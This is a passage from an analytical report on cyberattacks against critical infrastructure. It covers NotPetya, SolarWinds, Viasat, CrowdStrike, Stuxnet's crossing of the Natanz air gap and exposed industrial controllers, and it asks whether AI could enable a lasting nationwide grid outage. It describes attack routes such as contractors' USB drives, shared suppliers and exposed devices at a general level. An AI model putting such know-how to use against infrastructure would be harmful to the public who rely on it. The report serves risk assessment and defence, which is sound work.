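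The SolarWinds compromise, discovered in December 2020, also began with a hijacked update, but the attackers wanted information. They hid malicious code in an update to network-management software, and the US government linked them to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The White House later said that the attackers had compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, less than 1% of the 18,000 organisations they could have entered.

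The intruders controlled this operation far more tightly than Sandworm controlled NotPetya. Leaving most victims alone made discovery less likely and probably saved work. A shared update can let intruders into another network with almost no extra work, but somebody still has to explore that network and decide what to do there. The intruders did not cut off any service, so recovery meant finding and removing them, which took months.

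### How an attack on modems reached wind farms

On 24 February 2022, as Russian troops invaded Ukraine, attackers disabled tens of thousands of modems that connected people to the internet through the KA-SAT satellite. According to *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), by the satellite's owner, Viasat, the attackers broke into the network that staff used to manage the modems and sent damaging commands to many of them at once.

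American and European officials think the attackers wanted to disrupt the communications of Ukraine's government and military, according to The Record. Yet most of the customers who lost service were elsewhere in Europe. The modems all belonged to one section of the network, which covered many countries and was used mainly by households. The damage did not spread beyond that section, and Viasat's government and mobile customers on the same satellite kept their service.

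Those affected included the users of 5,800 wind turbines in central Europe, all made by the German company Enercon. The turbines had a combined capacity of more than 10 gigawatts, according to Evwind's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online*, which reprints a company statement. That is about eight times the capacity of the wind and solar farms that attackers deliberately targeted in Poland. Enercon called its losses collateral damage.

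The turbines kept generating power, as the Polish farms later did. In its first statement, carried by Evwind, Enercon said the turbines were running in automatic mode and only its service staff had lost contact with them, though The Record describes them as having malfunctioned. According to Power Technology, Germany's cybersecurity agency expected no effect on grid stability because grid companies had their own connections to the turbines and could still reduce their output if necessary.

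Here, variety helped within each site, which had two independent connections for different purposes. Differences between wind farms would have helped very little, because the attackers did not need to know that the wind farms existed.

Repairs took much longer than the attack. By 22 March, 677 wind farms were back online and 618 were still cut off, according to Windfair's *ENERCON regains control of more than 50% of captured turbines*. More than 95% of the turbines had been reconnected by 19 April, almost eight weeks after the attack. Many farms had no backup for the service connection, so workers had to replace hardware or set up a mobile link. Viasat says a factory reset could restore a disabled modem, but it shipped nearly 30,000 new ones because replacement was often quicker.

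### The CrowdStrike accident

On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Hospitals cancelled surgeries, airlines grounded planes and some American emergency call centres had outages lasting several hours, according to Communications of the ACM. The accident disrupted several sectors in many countries on the same day, which no known attack on control systems has done.

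Microsoft said the crash affected less than 1% of Windows devices (TechTarget, 2024). It presumably caused so much trouble because CrowdStrike sells mainly to large organisations. Market share is therefore a poor guide to the importance of a shared weakness, since a product on few computers can matter a great deal if those computers belong to airlines and hospitals.

The update crashed machines that were online during a 78-minute period, according to SC Media (2024). Five days later, more than 97% of the computers running the software were online again. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) puts the figure at about 99% after ten days. Recovery from a similar attack would probably be slower. CrowdStrike knew what it had broken and could help its customers fix it, and the data on the computers survived, whereas NotPetya was built to destroy data.

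| Incident | Number affected | What the victims shared | Control over the spread | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | About 500,000 computers in Ukraine; 65 countries reached | Accounting software, then Windows | Little | At Maersk, 5 days for key applications and 5 weeks for a full rebuild |
| SolarWinds, found in 2020 | About 18,000 organisations exposed; just over 100 exploited | Network management software | Tight | No outage; months to remove the intruders |
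| Viasat, 2022 | Tens of thousands of modems; 5,800 turbines lost their service link | One section of a satellite network | Confined to that section, but far beyond Ukraine | Network stable within days; over 95% of turbines reconnected in 8 weeks |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 (accident) | About 8.5 million computers | Security software | None needed; faulty update live for 78 minutes | 97% in 5 days, about 99% in 10 |

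### Widespread disruption and precise damage

None of these four incidents required an understanding of how a power station or a waterworks operates. Shared IT lets someone repeat a simple action, such as wiping a disk or crashing a computer, in many places. But making machinery behave in a chosen way has so far required knowledge of the particular site, as it did in Ukraine.

Stuxnet had features of both kinds of attack. It spread to millions of computers, Zetter says, but sabotaged only the Iranian enrichment plant at Natanz. Its makers obtained centrifuges like Iran's and tested the attack on them first. They also programmed Stuxnet to leave other equipment alone, so the lack of damage elsewhere does not prove that they couldn't have harmed other plants. But a program written to wear out centrifuges would have been little use against a water pump.

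The effort needed to attack the same hundred sites can therefore depend heavily on the attacker's goal. If all the sites use the same security software, an attacker might disable their office computers with 56 units of effort, however much their machinery differs. Taking precise control of a hundred different kinds of machinery would still require 650 units.

A crude attack on office computers can sometimes stop a physical service, even if the attackers know nothing about how the service works. In May 2021 criminals infected computers at Colonial Pipeline, which supplies 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut the pipeline down itself because it feared the infection would spread to the controls, and the pipeline stayed closed for nearly a week. The shutdown depended on the company's doubt that its office and control networks were properly separated.

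Precise attacks may also be getting easier to reuse. In 2022 investigators found Pipedream, a set of tools that an unnamed state had built for attacking industrial equipment. Lee told the Senate that it was the first such tool able to disrupt or destroy equipment in many different industries, because it relied on software and functions common to all of them. His company analysed Pipedream but also sells protection against such attacks. Pipedream was found before anyone used it, and nobody knows how well it would have worked at a real plant. Tools like this could make it easier to send commands to equipment from several manufacturers, but attackers would probably still have to work out which commands would do lasting harm at each site.

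### The monoculture debate

A farmer who plants a single crop can lose all of it to one disease. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) applied this reasoning to computers in *CyberInsecurity*, when Microsoft Windows had 94% of the US consumer market. They argued that spare computers protect against random faults, because two machines rarely break down by chance on the same day, but that spares of the same kind don't protect against an attack that works on all of them, which they said requires different kinds of computers. They proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in government or in any critical industry.

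A trade association that had opposed Microsoft during its antitrust case published the report, though the association said the group had reached its conclusions independently. Geer lost his job at the security firm @Stake after the report came out. Its central point has held up well, and NotPetya is probably the best example of what the group feared. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026), a paper on software flaws, cites the group's warning that one flaw in a dominant product exposes all its users at once.

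The proposed 50% limit would have done less than its proponents hoped. Attacking 100 sites takes 62 units with two designs instead of 56 with one, an increase of only about 11%. An attack on one operating system would still leave the other half of the computers working, and how much that helps depends on what those computers do. If two hospitals in a city use different systems, one can take the other's patients. But if a water utility uses one system for its pumps and another for treatment, an attack on either can stop the supply.

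The usual reply to Geer and colleagues is that variety puts too great a burden on defenders. Staff have to understand each product and keep up with its security fixes, and a town like Braham may struggle to do that for even one. Variety can also increase exposure. If each product had a 5% chance of containing a serious flaw that its user had not yet fixed, an organisation that relied on one product would be exposed 5% of the time, while one with five products, any of which would let an attacker in, would be exposed about 23% of the time.

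This reply is much weaker against variety between organisations than against variety within one. Ten utilities could each use a single product and still avoid all failing together, as long as they didn't all choose the same one. They would lose some of the savings from buying together and sharing staff, which Lee says pushed the industry towards common designs.

Microsoft tried to get some of the benefits of variety without the expense. In March 2006 it announced that Windows Vista would scramble parts of its code, so that an attack that worked on one computer might fail on another. CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reports that Geer felt vindicated by Microsoft's direction but still thought its dominance was as risky as before. He was right to be cautious, because scrambling can stop attacks that depend on how a program is arranged in memory, but not a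 malicious update or command that arrives through a trusted channel. Attackers used such channels in the NotPetya, SolarWinds and Viasat incidents.

### Fewer suppliers than brands

Industrial equipment comes from many manufacturers, but its software often varies less. Umbelino (2026), of the security firm Bitsight, reports in *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure* that more than 500 hardware makers use the same underlying software to run their PLCs, so a utility that buys from two of them for variety may still get the same flaw in both. Umbelino adds that contractors tend to repeat a configuration at every site they set up, as they may have done for some of the American water utilities. Buyers can also end up with a shared weakness by independently choosing the same popular product, as the Danish companies did with their firewalls.

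Even products that different people wrote from scratch can have the same faults. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026), a paper on making groups of AI agents reliable, cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written versions of a program sometimes failed together. Variety between suppliers therefore probably helps less than you would expect from the number of suppliers.

*Railroads as Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes a similar problem in rail, where railways often depend on a few suppliers with remote access and shared update systems. One compromised supplier could cause failures in seemingly independent parts of the railway, which undermines safety calculations that treat those failures as independent.

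Attackers can also learn about systems from suppliers. The SANS Institute, summarising Dragos's findings for 2025, says attackers increasingly targeted engineering firms and other contractors, which often hold detailed documents about many industrial sites. One break-in could provide leverage over dozens of operators. This weakens the argument from variety even when there are many designs, because an attacker who steals the plans may not have to spend 6 units learning each one. The theft from Micro-Comm is a possible example.

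The most detailed figures on concentration are for solar inverters, which convert the current from solar panels into the kind used by the grid. Most modern inverters are connected to the internet. IEA's *Inverter supply chains and cybersecurity* (2026) estimates that China had about 80% of the world's capacity for making solar and battery inverters in 2025. This share matters to governments worried about what China might order its manufacturers to do. It is much weaker evidence of what an independent hacker could do, because Chinese factories make many brands and models.

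Figures for individual companies are more useful for that purpose. Twelve inverter manufacturers supplied 85% of the world market in 2023, and seven brands could each control more than 10 gigawatts remotely, according to the trade publication pv Europe. It also cites simulations in which an attack on just 3 gigawatts had a significant impact on the European grid. An expert quoted by DW puts the amount needed for major disruption at about 10 gigawatts. The true figure would depend on the grid's spare capacity at the time. No one is known to have used Chinese-made inverters to shut down part of a European grid.

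Inverters are a worrying exception to the pattern that crude attacks have little physical effect. Unlike the RTUs at the Polish farms, they carry all of a solar farm's power, so switching them off would stop its supply. An attacker who could switch them off through one manufacturer's remote service might not need to know much about any individual farm.

More variety in inverters could be fairly cheap. The IEA estimates that buying inverters from outside the countries the EU considers high-risk adds just under 2% to the cost of a large solar project. For small installations, the extra cost is about 3–4% with one common type of inverter but around 20% with some others. The EU has announced limits on funding for projects that use inverters from high-risk countries, though the limits probably won't cover most rooftop systems. Changing the country of origin also doesn't necessarily add variety.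 If most European projects switched to the same two manufacturers, an attacker would have only two designs to learn.

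## Does disconnecting control systems keep intruders out?

Identical equipment is much less of a problem if attackers can't reach it. The method hackers used against American water systems in July 2026 would not have worked on a controller without an internet connection. But people use "isolated" to describe several arrangements of control systems, some of which are much worse than others at keeping intruders out.

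### What counts as isolated

Besides air gaps and segmentation, people use "isolated" for three other arrangements. A one-way link, or data diode, carries readings out of a plant but physically cannot carry anything in, so managers can watch a process from an office but not change it. A private mobile network connects remote equipment over the phone system without putting it on the public internet. Some equipment described as isolated is on the public internet and protected only by obscurity.

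| Arrangement | What it prevents | What can still get in |
|---|---|---|
| Air gap | Entry over any network | Laptops and USB drives that people carry in |
| One-way link | Commands and malware arriving over that link | Carried media, or a second connection |
| Segmentation | Easy movement from the office network to the controls | An intruder with the right passwords, or with control of the firewall |
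| Private mobile network | Direct access from the public internet | An intruder already on the private network |
| Obscurity | Very little | Anyone who looks |

Obscurity fails because search engines such as Shodan and Censys scan the internet and list the devices that respond. *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026) reports that CISA now recommends that utilities use these tools to check their own exposure.

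A private mobile network keeps equipment out of such searches, but one insecure member can endanger the others. In Poland, the intruders used such a network to get from a wind farm to a heat plant.

### How Stuxnet got into Natanz

The classic breach of an air gap is the Stuxnet attack on Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. One of the fullest accounts is *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) by Ralph Langner, an industrial security consultant whose laboratory analysed the code.

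By his account, the attackers avoided the plant's own defences by infecting its contractors' computers. The contractors had weaker security and were allowed inside, so sooner or later one would bring in an infected laptop or USB drive and connect it to the equipment.

Stuxnet had two main versions. Somebody uploaded a copy of the first to a public virus-checking service in 2007, but the antivirus industry took six years to recognise it. The second could spread by itself between computers that shared a network or exchanged USB drives. Langner infers that the attackers added this ability because they had lost contact with whoever had been taking the malware inside.

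The change helped to expose the operation. Contractors at Natanz carried the second version to their other clients. It eventually reached roughly 100,000 computers worldwide according to Langner, or millions according to Zetter. In 2010 a little-known Belarusian antivirus company came across it and alerted the rest of the industry. That August, Iran's national telecommunications provider blocked the servers the attackers had been using to monitor and adjust the campaign. The attackers could not stop the copies already running on the plant's controllers, because they had never built in a way to do so.

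Langner argues that Stuxnet's makers must have expected it to spread, because it sent them details of each infected computer. He rejects the popular explanation that a programming error caused the spread.

### What Stuxnet cost and what it achieved

Published estimates of the effort behind Stuxnet measure different things. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier*, by the security firm Symantec, sets out an attack scenario that it describes as speculation. The estimate usually quoted from the dossier is five to ten core developers working for about six months, which leaves out everyone else involved. Maschmeyer's figure of five years covers the whole development.

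Langner gives no headcount or price, and no reliable public dollar figure exists. He argues that criminals and terrorists could not have carried out the project because it required tests on working centrifuges. He also estimates that well over half the development cost went into hiding the attack. If so, a state that didn't mind being noticed could have done something similar for much less.

The damage Stuxnet did is uncertain too. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, found that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. Iranian centrifuges often broke, but not usually in such numbers. Stuxnet is a plausible cause, though Langner notes that the 2009 problems at Natanz could in theory have had a different cause.

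Langner estimates that the attack delayed Iran's nuclear programme by about two years. He thinks the attackers deliberately wore the centrifuges out slowly, because destroying them all at once would have gained no more time. In the summer of 2010 Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in storage. Unlike an air gap, spare equipment shortens recovery no matter how the intruder got in.

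The air gap failed at Natanz, but crossing it took a state years of work, all for one site. The gap also made the attackers depend on other people's movements. When this apparently stopped working, they switched to a way of spreading that made discovery much more likely.

Langner is more pessimistic, arguing that Stuxnet was expensive because its target was unique and its makers wanted to stay hidden. Ordinary power stations and waterworks use standard products from a few suppliers, so an attacker could give up precision and hit many of them without a state's resources. The attacks in Poland and the United States fit this prediction quite well. But the attackers reached those sites over networks, so their success isn't evidence that anyone could compromise many air-gapped sites.

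### Seventeen ways across the gap

Other attackers have crossed air gaps, nearly always to steal information. ESET (2021) reviewed all the publicly known malware built for isolated networks and counted 17 toolkits over about 15 years. All were designed for espionage, and at least one, presumably Stuxnet, was also designed for sabotage. All 17 used USB drives. Academics have demonstrated many other, more exotic ways to get data out of an isolated computer, but ESET found no confirmed case of attackers using them.

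ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group with air gap capable tools targets systems in Europe* (2024) describes a group that built two toolsets for isolated government systems within five years, again to steal data. One of its targets was a South Asian embassy in Belarus. These two bring the earlier list to at least 19 toolsets.

The true number is probably higher. Security companies discover much new malware through reports that their products send automatically, and a computer on an isolated network can't send them. Several of the 17 had been active for years before anyone exposed them. An air gap therefore makes an intrusion less likely but can also make it last longer.

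This list is short, even allowing for missing cases. It counts tools rather than victims, so it isn't directly comparable with the hundred or more water systems that hackers targeted in July 2026. But many governments badly want the secrets on isolated networks, so the list would presumably be longer if those networks were easy to break into. Sabotage is harder than spying because it also requires knowledge of the machinery.

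### How many control systems are online anyway

Many control systems can be reached directly from the internet. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) reports about 134,000 exposed industrial devices worldwide in early 2026, including more than 40,000 in the United States. Umbelino found around 170,000 to 180,000 a month through most of 2025. These counts aren't directly comparable, because the firms scan for different things and a month of scanning catches devices that are only sometimes online.

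These totals overstate the danger to essential services. They include equipment such as heating and lighting controls in commercial buildings, and an attacker couldn't necessarily take over every device that answers a scan. One site can also appear several times. Cheek (2026), in *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks*, grouped a sample of 434 exposed American addresses by how close together they were and found about 285 separate installations. He also found decoys that researchers had set up to attract hackers. In August 2026 Censys removed some devices from its count because they were probably not real control systems, according to its *State of the Internet 2026 Preview* (2026).

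Owners may not know that their equipment is online. About 70% of the devices Censys found are on consumer or mobile networks. Cheek thinks contractors and suppliers installed a substantial share of the exposed American controllers he studied, and that these are missing from the operators' records. He is only moderately confident, because a scan can't show who owns a device. Udinmwen (2026), in *42% of security flaws found across US water equipment have no fix*, reports a similar suspicion about water utilities. A manager could believe a plant is air-gapped while a contractor's modem connects one of its pumps to the internet.

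These owners are also hard to warn. When researchers find a controller on a mobile network, the public records usually name the phone company, which has no authority over the equipment. Censys says the utility may never hear about the discovery.

### Did the 2026 warnings reduce exposure?

Geller (2026) reported in October, in *Internet exposure of AI tools, ICS devices continues to grow*, that hacking campaigns had made little difference to how much important equipment was online. The 4% rise in the Censys report doesn't show whether the 2026 warnings worked, because it compares 2024 with early 2026, before the agencies issued the first warning in April.

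Counts of Rockwell Automation equipment are more useful because the July attackers targeted the company's controllers. Censys' *Iranian-Affiliated APT Targeting of Rockwell/Allen-Bradley PLCs* (2026) reports 3,891 exposed devices in the United States in April, and Censys' *CISA Alert* (2026) reports 2,945 on 30 July. Forescout (2026), which used a different search engine, found that the worldwide number fell by almost half between March 2020 and June 2026, then rose slightly by early August.

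| Devices | Earlier count | Later count | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All industrial, worldwide (Censys) | About 129,000 in 2024 | About 134,000 in early 2026 | Up 4% |
| Rockwell, United States (Censys) | 3,891 in April 2026 | 2,945 on 30 July 2026 | Down 24% |
| Rockwell, worldwide (Forescout) | 7,814 in March 2020 | 4,169 in June 2026 | Down 47% |
| Rockwell, worldwide (Forescout) | 4,169 in June 2026 | 4,407 on 3 August 2026 | Up 6% |

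The fall between April and July looks like a response to the first warning, but Cheek cautions that two snapshots can't prove it. Many of these devices drop off the internet and come back. He found 1,512 American controllers at one moment and 2,810 over a month, so an owner who checks once and finds nothing may have checked at the wrong time.

The April warning probably persuaded some owners to disconnect their equipment. There is no good evidence that the number of exposed devices fell further after the July attacks, but Forescout's last count came only a week later, too soon for most utilities to have rearranged their networks. Udinmwen reported at the end of November that hundreds of water controllers were still exposed.

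### Colonial Pipeline

Keeping intruders out of control systems doesn't guarantee that a service will continue. Colonial Pipeline closed its fuel pipeline in 2021 to keep malware on its office computers from reaching the control network "if it had not already", according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Senators query Colonial Pipeline CEO about cyberattack shutdown*.

The ransomware apparently never reached Colonial Pipeline's operational systems. KVIA's *Colonial Pipeline CEO grilled on Capitol Hill after crippling ransomware attack* reported that US authorities later said there was no evidence the attack had affected them. Although the criminals had no known access to the control systems, several states had fuel shortages for more than a week, according to The Hill's *Colonial Pipeline CEO grilled over ransomware attack*.

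Fortune (2021) describes the company working "feverishly" to find out whether the intruders had reached the operational systems. If staff could have quickly confirmed that these systems were clean and properly separated, they might have kept the fuel moving. Segmentation is therefore more valuable when operators can check it during an attack.

Manual operation was only a partial substitute. Joseph Blount, the chief executive, told senators that many of the older workers who knew how to run the pipeline by hand had been retiring. The company ran some sections manually, but its executives decided it would be faster to pay the ransom and restart the computerised controls.

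### What isolation costs the operator

Utilities connect their equipment to save labor and catch faults sooner. In Plymouth, Minnesota, the July attack affected 16 water towers and sewage pumping stations. Inspecting all of them three times a day, at 20 minutes a visit including the drive, would take 16 hours a day, or nearly three full-time workers over a seven-day week. Problems that began between visits would go unnoticed for hours, so disconnecting the equipment could make ordinary faults more harmful.

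Plymouth disconnected its equipment from the mobile network until staff had dealt with the breach, according to ASIS International's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants* (2026). Disconnecting equipment for a few days is much easier than keeping it disconnected permanently. Maintenance also gets harder, because a supplier who could have fixed a fault remotely has to send an engineer, and the engineer's laptop is the kind of device that carried Stuxnet into Natanz.

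In its August guidance, which Paganini quotes, CISA tells utilities to remove the remote connections they don't need and route the rest through a secure gateway. Forescout also suggests private mobile networks. These are sensible alternatives to full disconnection, but a gateway can itself have flaws, as the Danish firewalls did.

Small towns may struggle to manage even this. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, has called for at least $3 billion in new federal money for state and local cybersecurity, according to ASIS International. She wants some of it to pay for replacing old water controls and making sure staff can run plants without computers.

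### One site or a hundred

Isolation probably does more to limit the number of sites an attacker can hit than to protect any one of them. In the earlier invented example about variety, learning a design took 6 units of work and attacking each site took another 0.5. Suppose that crossing an air gap adds 5 units, because the attacker has to get malware to someone who will carry it inside.

| Target | No air gap | Air gaps crossed one by one | One crossing opens 20 sites |
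|---|---|---|---|
| 1 site | 6.5 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 100 identical sites | 56 | 556 | 81 |

Disconnecting a single target less than doubles the work for a determined attacker. Disconnecting a hundred identical sites raises the work almost tenfold, to nearly the 650 units needed for a hundred connected sites that are all different. A utility that can't afford unusual equipment could get much of the same protection by disconnecting the equipment it has.

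The last column shows how a shared contractor could undo most of this protection. If one contractor takes the same laptop to 20 sites, the air gaps are no longer independent obstacles, and the work for a hundred sites falls to 81 units. Stuxnet reached other organisations in much the same way.

Even then, an attacker who wanted to disable many isolated sites on a chosen day would struggle to know whether the malware was still in place at each one, or to give it new orders. About half the toolsets in ESET's review could only send information out, so their operators could not send commands in.

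## How far is the record from a nationwide, lasting outage?

No known cyberattack has cut off a large city's power for even a day, and takeover scenarios require a far larger and longer outage than that. As of March 2026, the United States had avoided a large-scale breach of its grid, McDonnell reported in *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (2026).

The most useful public estimate of the gap is in Matthew van der Merwe's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in July 2026. He estimates that a cyberattack would have to leave around 100 million people without power for roughly a week to do $100 billion of economic damage. That is about 10,000 times as much disruption as any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused.

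### Checking the estimate

An estimate of $100 billion for a week-long outage affecting 100 million people works out to about $143 per person per day. The US economy produces roughly $250 per person per day, so the estimate equals a little over half of normal output. That seems reasonable. Some businesses reduce their losses by using generators or catching up later, but spoiled food and damaged equipment add to the cost.

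The gap is also roughly four orders of magnitude if disruption means the number of people affected multiplied by the hours they go without power. The 2015 attack in Ukraine cut off about 225,000 customers for up to six hours. Assuming 2.5 people per customer, that is at most 3.4 million person-hours. GovAI's scenario comes to 16.8 billion person-hours, about 5,000 times as many, and the true ratio is higher because many Ukrainians got their power back sooner.

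The table applies the same measure to some accidental blackouts. Its figures count everyone affected as without power for the full time given, so most of them are too high.

| Blackout | People affected | Duration | Share of GovAI's scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 (cyberattack) | Perhaps 560,000 | Up to 6 hours | 0.02% |
| England and Wales, 2019 (accident) | About 1 million | 2 hours | 0.01% |
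| New York, 1977 (accident) | 9 million | 25 hours | 1.3% |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 (accident) | About 55 million | Up to 10 hours for most | 3.3% |
| GovAI's scenario | 100 million | 1 week | 100% |

The largest grid cyberattack with published figures was about as disruptive as a British outage that began when two generators shut down together. Engineers restored power in the British outage after two hours, according to UK Construction Media's *Power outtage trivial compared to directed cyberattack*.

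Compared with the Ukrainian attack, GovAI's scenario affects about 180 times as many people and lasts 28 times as long. The gap in the number of people is larger, but accidents have cut off tens of millions of customers at once. None of the blackouts in the table lasted much longer than a day, so the duration is probably harder to achieve.

Even this scenario isn't nationwide, since 100 million people are less than a third of the US population. The mainland also has three main grids with limited connections between them, so a failure that spread through one would be unlikely to take down the others.

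### Why no single breakthrough would be enough

GovAI looked at two kinds of attack, one that damages important equipment and one that starts a spreading blackout and then keeps the power off. It found no single narrow technical bottleneck in either, and said the main constraint appears to be the capacity to coordinate many different abilities in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets. If one rare skill were the only obstacle, an AI that supplied it could suddenly make the whole attack possible, and developers could test their models for that skill.

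In Ukraine in 2022, attackers needed at least 51 days inside a single energy company to prepare an attack on eight substations, and the attack failed. If each of 100 organisations took two months, a single team would need almost 17 years, by which time it would probably have lost its access to the first victims. Seventeen teams could finish in about a year, but they would have to stay hidden in every organisation and then act together. Shared equipment and passwords would shorten the work, as they did at the Polish wind farms.

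A separate risk model also suggests that the number of targets would be large. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a hypothetical attack on one of the largest American electricity companies, in which about one million of its seven to nine million customers lose power. At 2.5 people per customer, it would take 40 attacks of that size to reach 100 million people. A spreading failure could reduce that number, but few companies are that large, so many of the attacks would have to be on smaller ones.

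GovAI considers a $10 billion attack "qualitatively easier". If losses are proportional to the number of people affected and the length of the outage, $10 billion corresponds to 100 million people without power for 17 hours, or 10 million for a week. The 17-hour outage would not have to outlast engineers' first efforts to restart the grid, which is probably a large part of why the attack would be easier.

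There are also precedents for losses of roughly that size. According to *Lights Out* (Johansmeyer, 2025), which compares cyberattacks with other causes of blackouts, the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States and southern Canada affected about 50 million people and cost just under $10 billion at most. NotPetya caused $10 billion in damage without attacking a grid. In Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, GovAI's John Halstead calls it potentially the costliest cyberattack in history, though Johansmeyer implies that an incident in 2004 cost more, perhaps close to $40 billion. Either way, a $100 billion attack would cost much more than any previous one. Johansmeyer puts the total cost of all catastrophic cyber incidents since 1998 at about $326 billion.

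GovAI concludes that the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for expensive safeguards specifically against it. An AI that let unskilled people carry out such an attack would probably pose worse dangers in other fields. The most capable states may already be able to carry one out, though fear of retaliation seems to restrain them. GovAI thinks the $10 billion scenario may be a better warning sign.

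### The Lloyd's scenario

An older scenario has much higher losses. In 2015 the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge published *Business Blackout*, in which hackers damage generators in the north-eastern United States and cut power to 93 million people across fifteen states and Washington, D.C. Insurance Journal reported an estimated cost of $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version.

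Johansmeyer, who used to run an insurance data service, finds this hard to believe. The scenario affects less than twice as many people as the 2003 blackout but costs more than 24 times as much. He also notes that a 2023 Lloyd's scenario about an attack on the financial system put losses at $3.5 trillion, nearly 90 times the highest figure he accepts for any real cyber incident.

His comparison with 2003 is a fair warning, but it leaves out duration. At GovAI's rate of $143 per person per day, $243 billion would correspond to 93 million people without power for about 18 days, and $1 trillion to about 75 days. Lloyd's loss estimates would not be absurd if the blackout lasted that long for everyone, and they also include costs that continue after power returns, such as physical damage and broken supply chains. The scenario's weaker part is its premise that hackers could wreck enough generators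 to keep the power off.

Johansmeyer argues that damage from cyberattacks is usually reversible, and most of the record supports him. In a database of 873 cyber operations between 2005 and 2023, he found only eight that destroyed data or sabotaged something in the energy sector, and he says none had a lasting effect. Exceptions include Stuxnet, which probably broke centrifuges, and the attack in Poland, which ruined some communications equipment. But no cyberattack is known to have destroyed a large part of a grid's generating capacity.

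The scenario also requires only a low success rate. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that the hackers could black out the region by disabling just 10% of the generators they target.

Whether that is realistic depends on how much spare capacity the grid has and how it reacts. Operators plan for the sudden loss of any single important component, but an attack could remove several. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University warn that simulations of such attacks often give conflicting results because they treat reserves and automatic disconnection of customers differently. Many also use artificial or outdated grid layouts. Unrealistic reserves in a model can make a grid look too fragile, but most studies assume normal conditions, so they may miss weaknesses that appear when the grid is under strain.

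Some of the disagreement about cost is about how people would behave. New York's 1965 blackout caused no unrest, but its 1977 blackout did, and Johansmeyer cites an estimate that the unrest accounted for up to 80% of the economic damage. He thinks 1977 was unusual. A catalogue of American catastrophes going back to 1949 links no civil unrest to any natural disaster, even though hurricanes have caused long and widespread blackouts. But people in a hurricane's path usually know that help is coming from outside. They might behave differently if the blackout had also reached the places that normally send it.

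### What decides how long a blackout lasts

Electricity supply has to match demand from moment to moment. When the two differ too much, or the voltage moves outside safe limits, protective relays disconnect lines and generators before they are damaged. These disconnections can turn a local problem into a widespread blackout, but they also leave most of the equipment working, which makes a quick recovery possible.

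The Iberian blackout of April 2025, which was over within a day, shows how quickly power can be restored. Many people at first suspected hackers, according to the World Economic Forum (2025). Spain's top criminal court opened an investigation into possible sabotage, but the grid operator said its early checks had found "no intrusion". The generators had disconnected automatically, and most could start again once the grid was ready.

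Restarting a dead grid is slow because most power stations need electricity to start. Engineers begin with the few that can start alone, such as some hydroelectric plants, or bring in power from a neighbouring grid. They then reconnect lines and customers a section at a time, keeping supply and demand in balance. Spain brought in power through its connections with France and Morocco. A country whose neighbours were also blacked out would have to rely on its own stations.

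Physical damage is a much more serious problem. Manufacturers build the largest transformers to order, which can take more than a year, and few companies keep many spares. Hurricane Maria destroyed much of Puerto Rico's grid in September 2017, and some residents waited almost a year for power. A modern power system can therefore have a lasting outage, but the hurricane broke poles and lines across a whole island, and no hacker has come close to causing that much physical damage.

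Recovering from an attack would probably be harder than the Iberian recovery was. Spanish and Portuguese engineers could trust what their screens showed, and nobody was trying to undo their work. After an attack, engineers might have to check whether the intruders were still inside before reconnecting anything. At the smaller Polish heat plant, the intruders were still in the network more than two hours after staff began repairs.

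Operators can restore service before they finish cleaning up their networks. The Ukrainian companies in 2015 restored power long before they had repaired theirs. In a SANS Institute survey (2025), almost one in five industrial incidents took more than a month to fully remediate, but service was not necessarily out for that long. The clean-up time matters mainly because an operator working with damaged computers is less able to cope with a second attack.

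### How a power failure spreads

One long power failure can cause much of the disruption that separate intrusions in each sector would, however different the sectors' software and equipment are. In the Lloyd's scenario, ports close, transport breaks down, and water supplies fail because the pumps are electric. More people die as health and safety systems stop working.

The Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies (2020) describes a similar scenario in Britain, in which a carefully prepared attack on electricity distribution in the south and east affects 9 to 13 million customers and disrupts other infrastructure. Both scenarios show how sectors depend on one another, but they assume that the attack on the grid succeeds, so they are not evidence that it would.

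Each service can rely on its own batteries, fuel and stored water during a short blackout, but in a long one they all need resupply at about the same time.

Suppose a region has 600 hospitals, pumping stations and phone exchanges, each with enough generator fuel for three days. None needs a delivery in the first three days of a blackout, but after that the region needs an average of 200 deliveries a day. The drivers need fuel too, the depots need power for their pumps, and somebody has to decide who gets fuel first while many phones aren't working. A six-day blackout could therefore do much more than twice the harm of a three-day one.

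For the same reason, a cost estimate that assumes a constant $143 per person per day would probably be too high for the first hours, when reserves cover the most important services, and too low once the reserves run out.

The government's response could ease or worsen the shortage. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* says the US government needs to handle smaller cyberattacks better, especially by improving coordination between agencies and central leadership in an emergency. It would be harder to respond to an attack that left hundreds of operators competing for fuel and repair crews.

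A power outage can also disrupt the services needed to restore the grid. Repair crews need phone service, vehicle fuel and water, all of which become scarcer the longer the power is off. Grid companies have their own communications and backup supplies, which is one reason the Iberian engineers could finish the restart while the public phone network was failing.

Attacking the power grid could spare an attacker separate campaigns against water, phones and hospitals, but GovAI's estimate suggests that a grid attack large enough to do this would itself involve dozens to hundreds of targets.

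### How long staff could run things by hand

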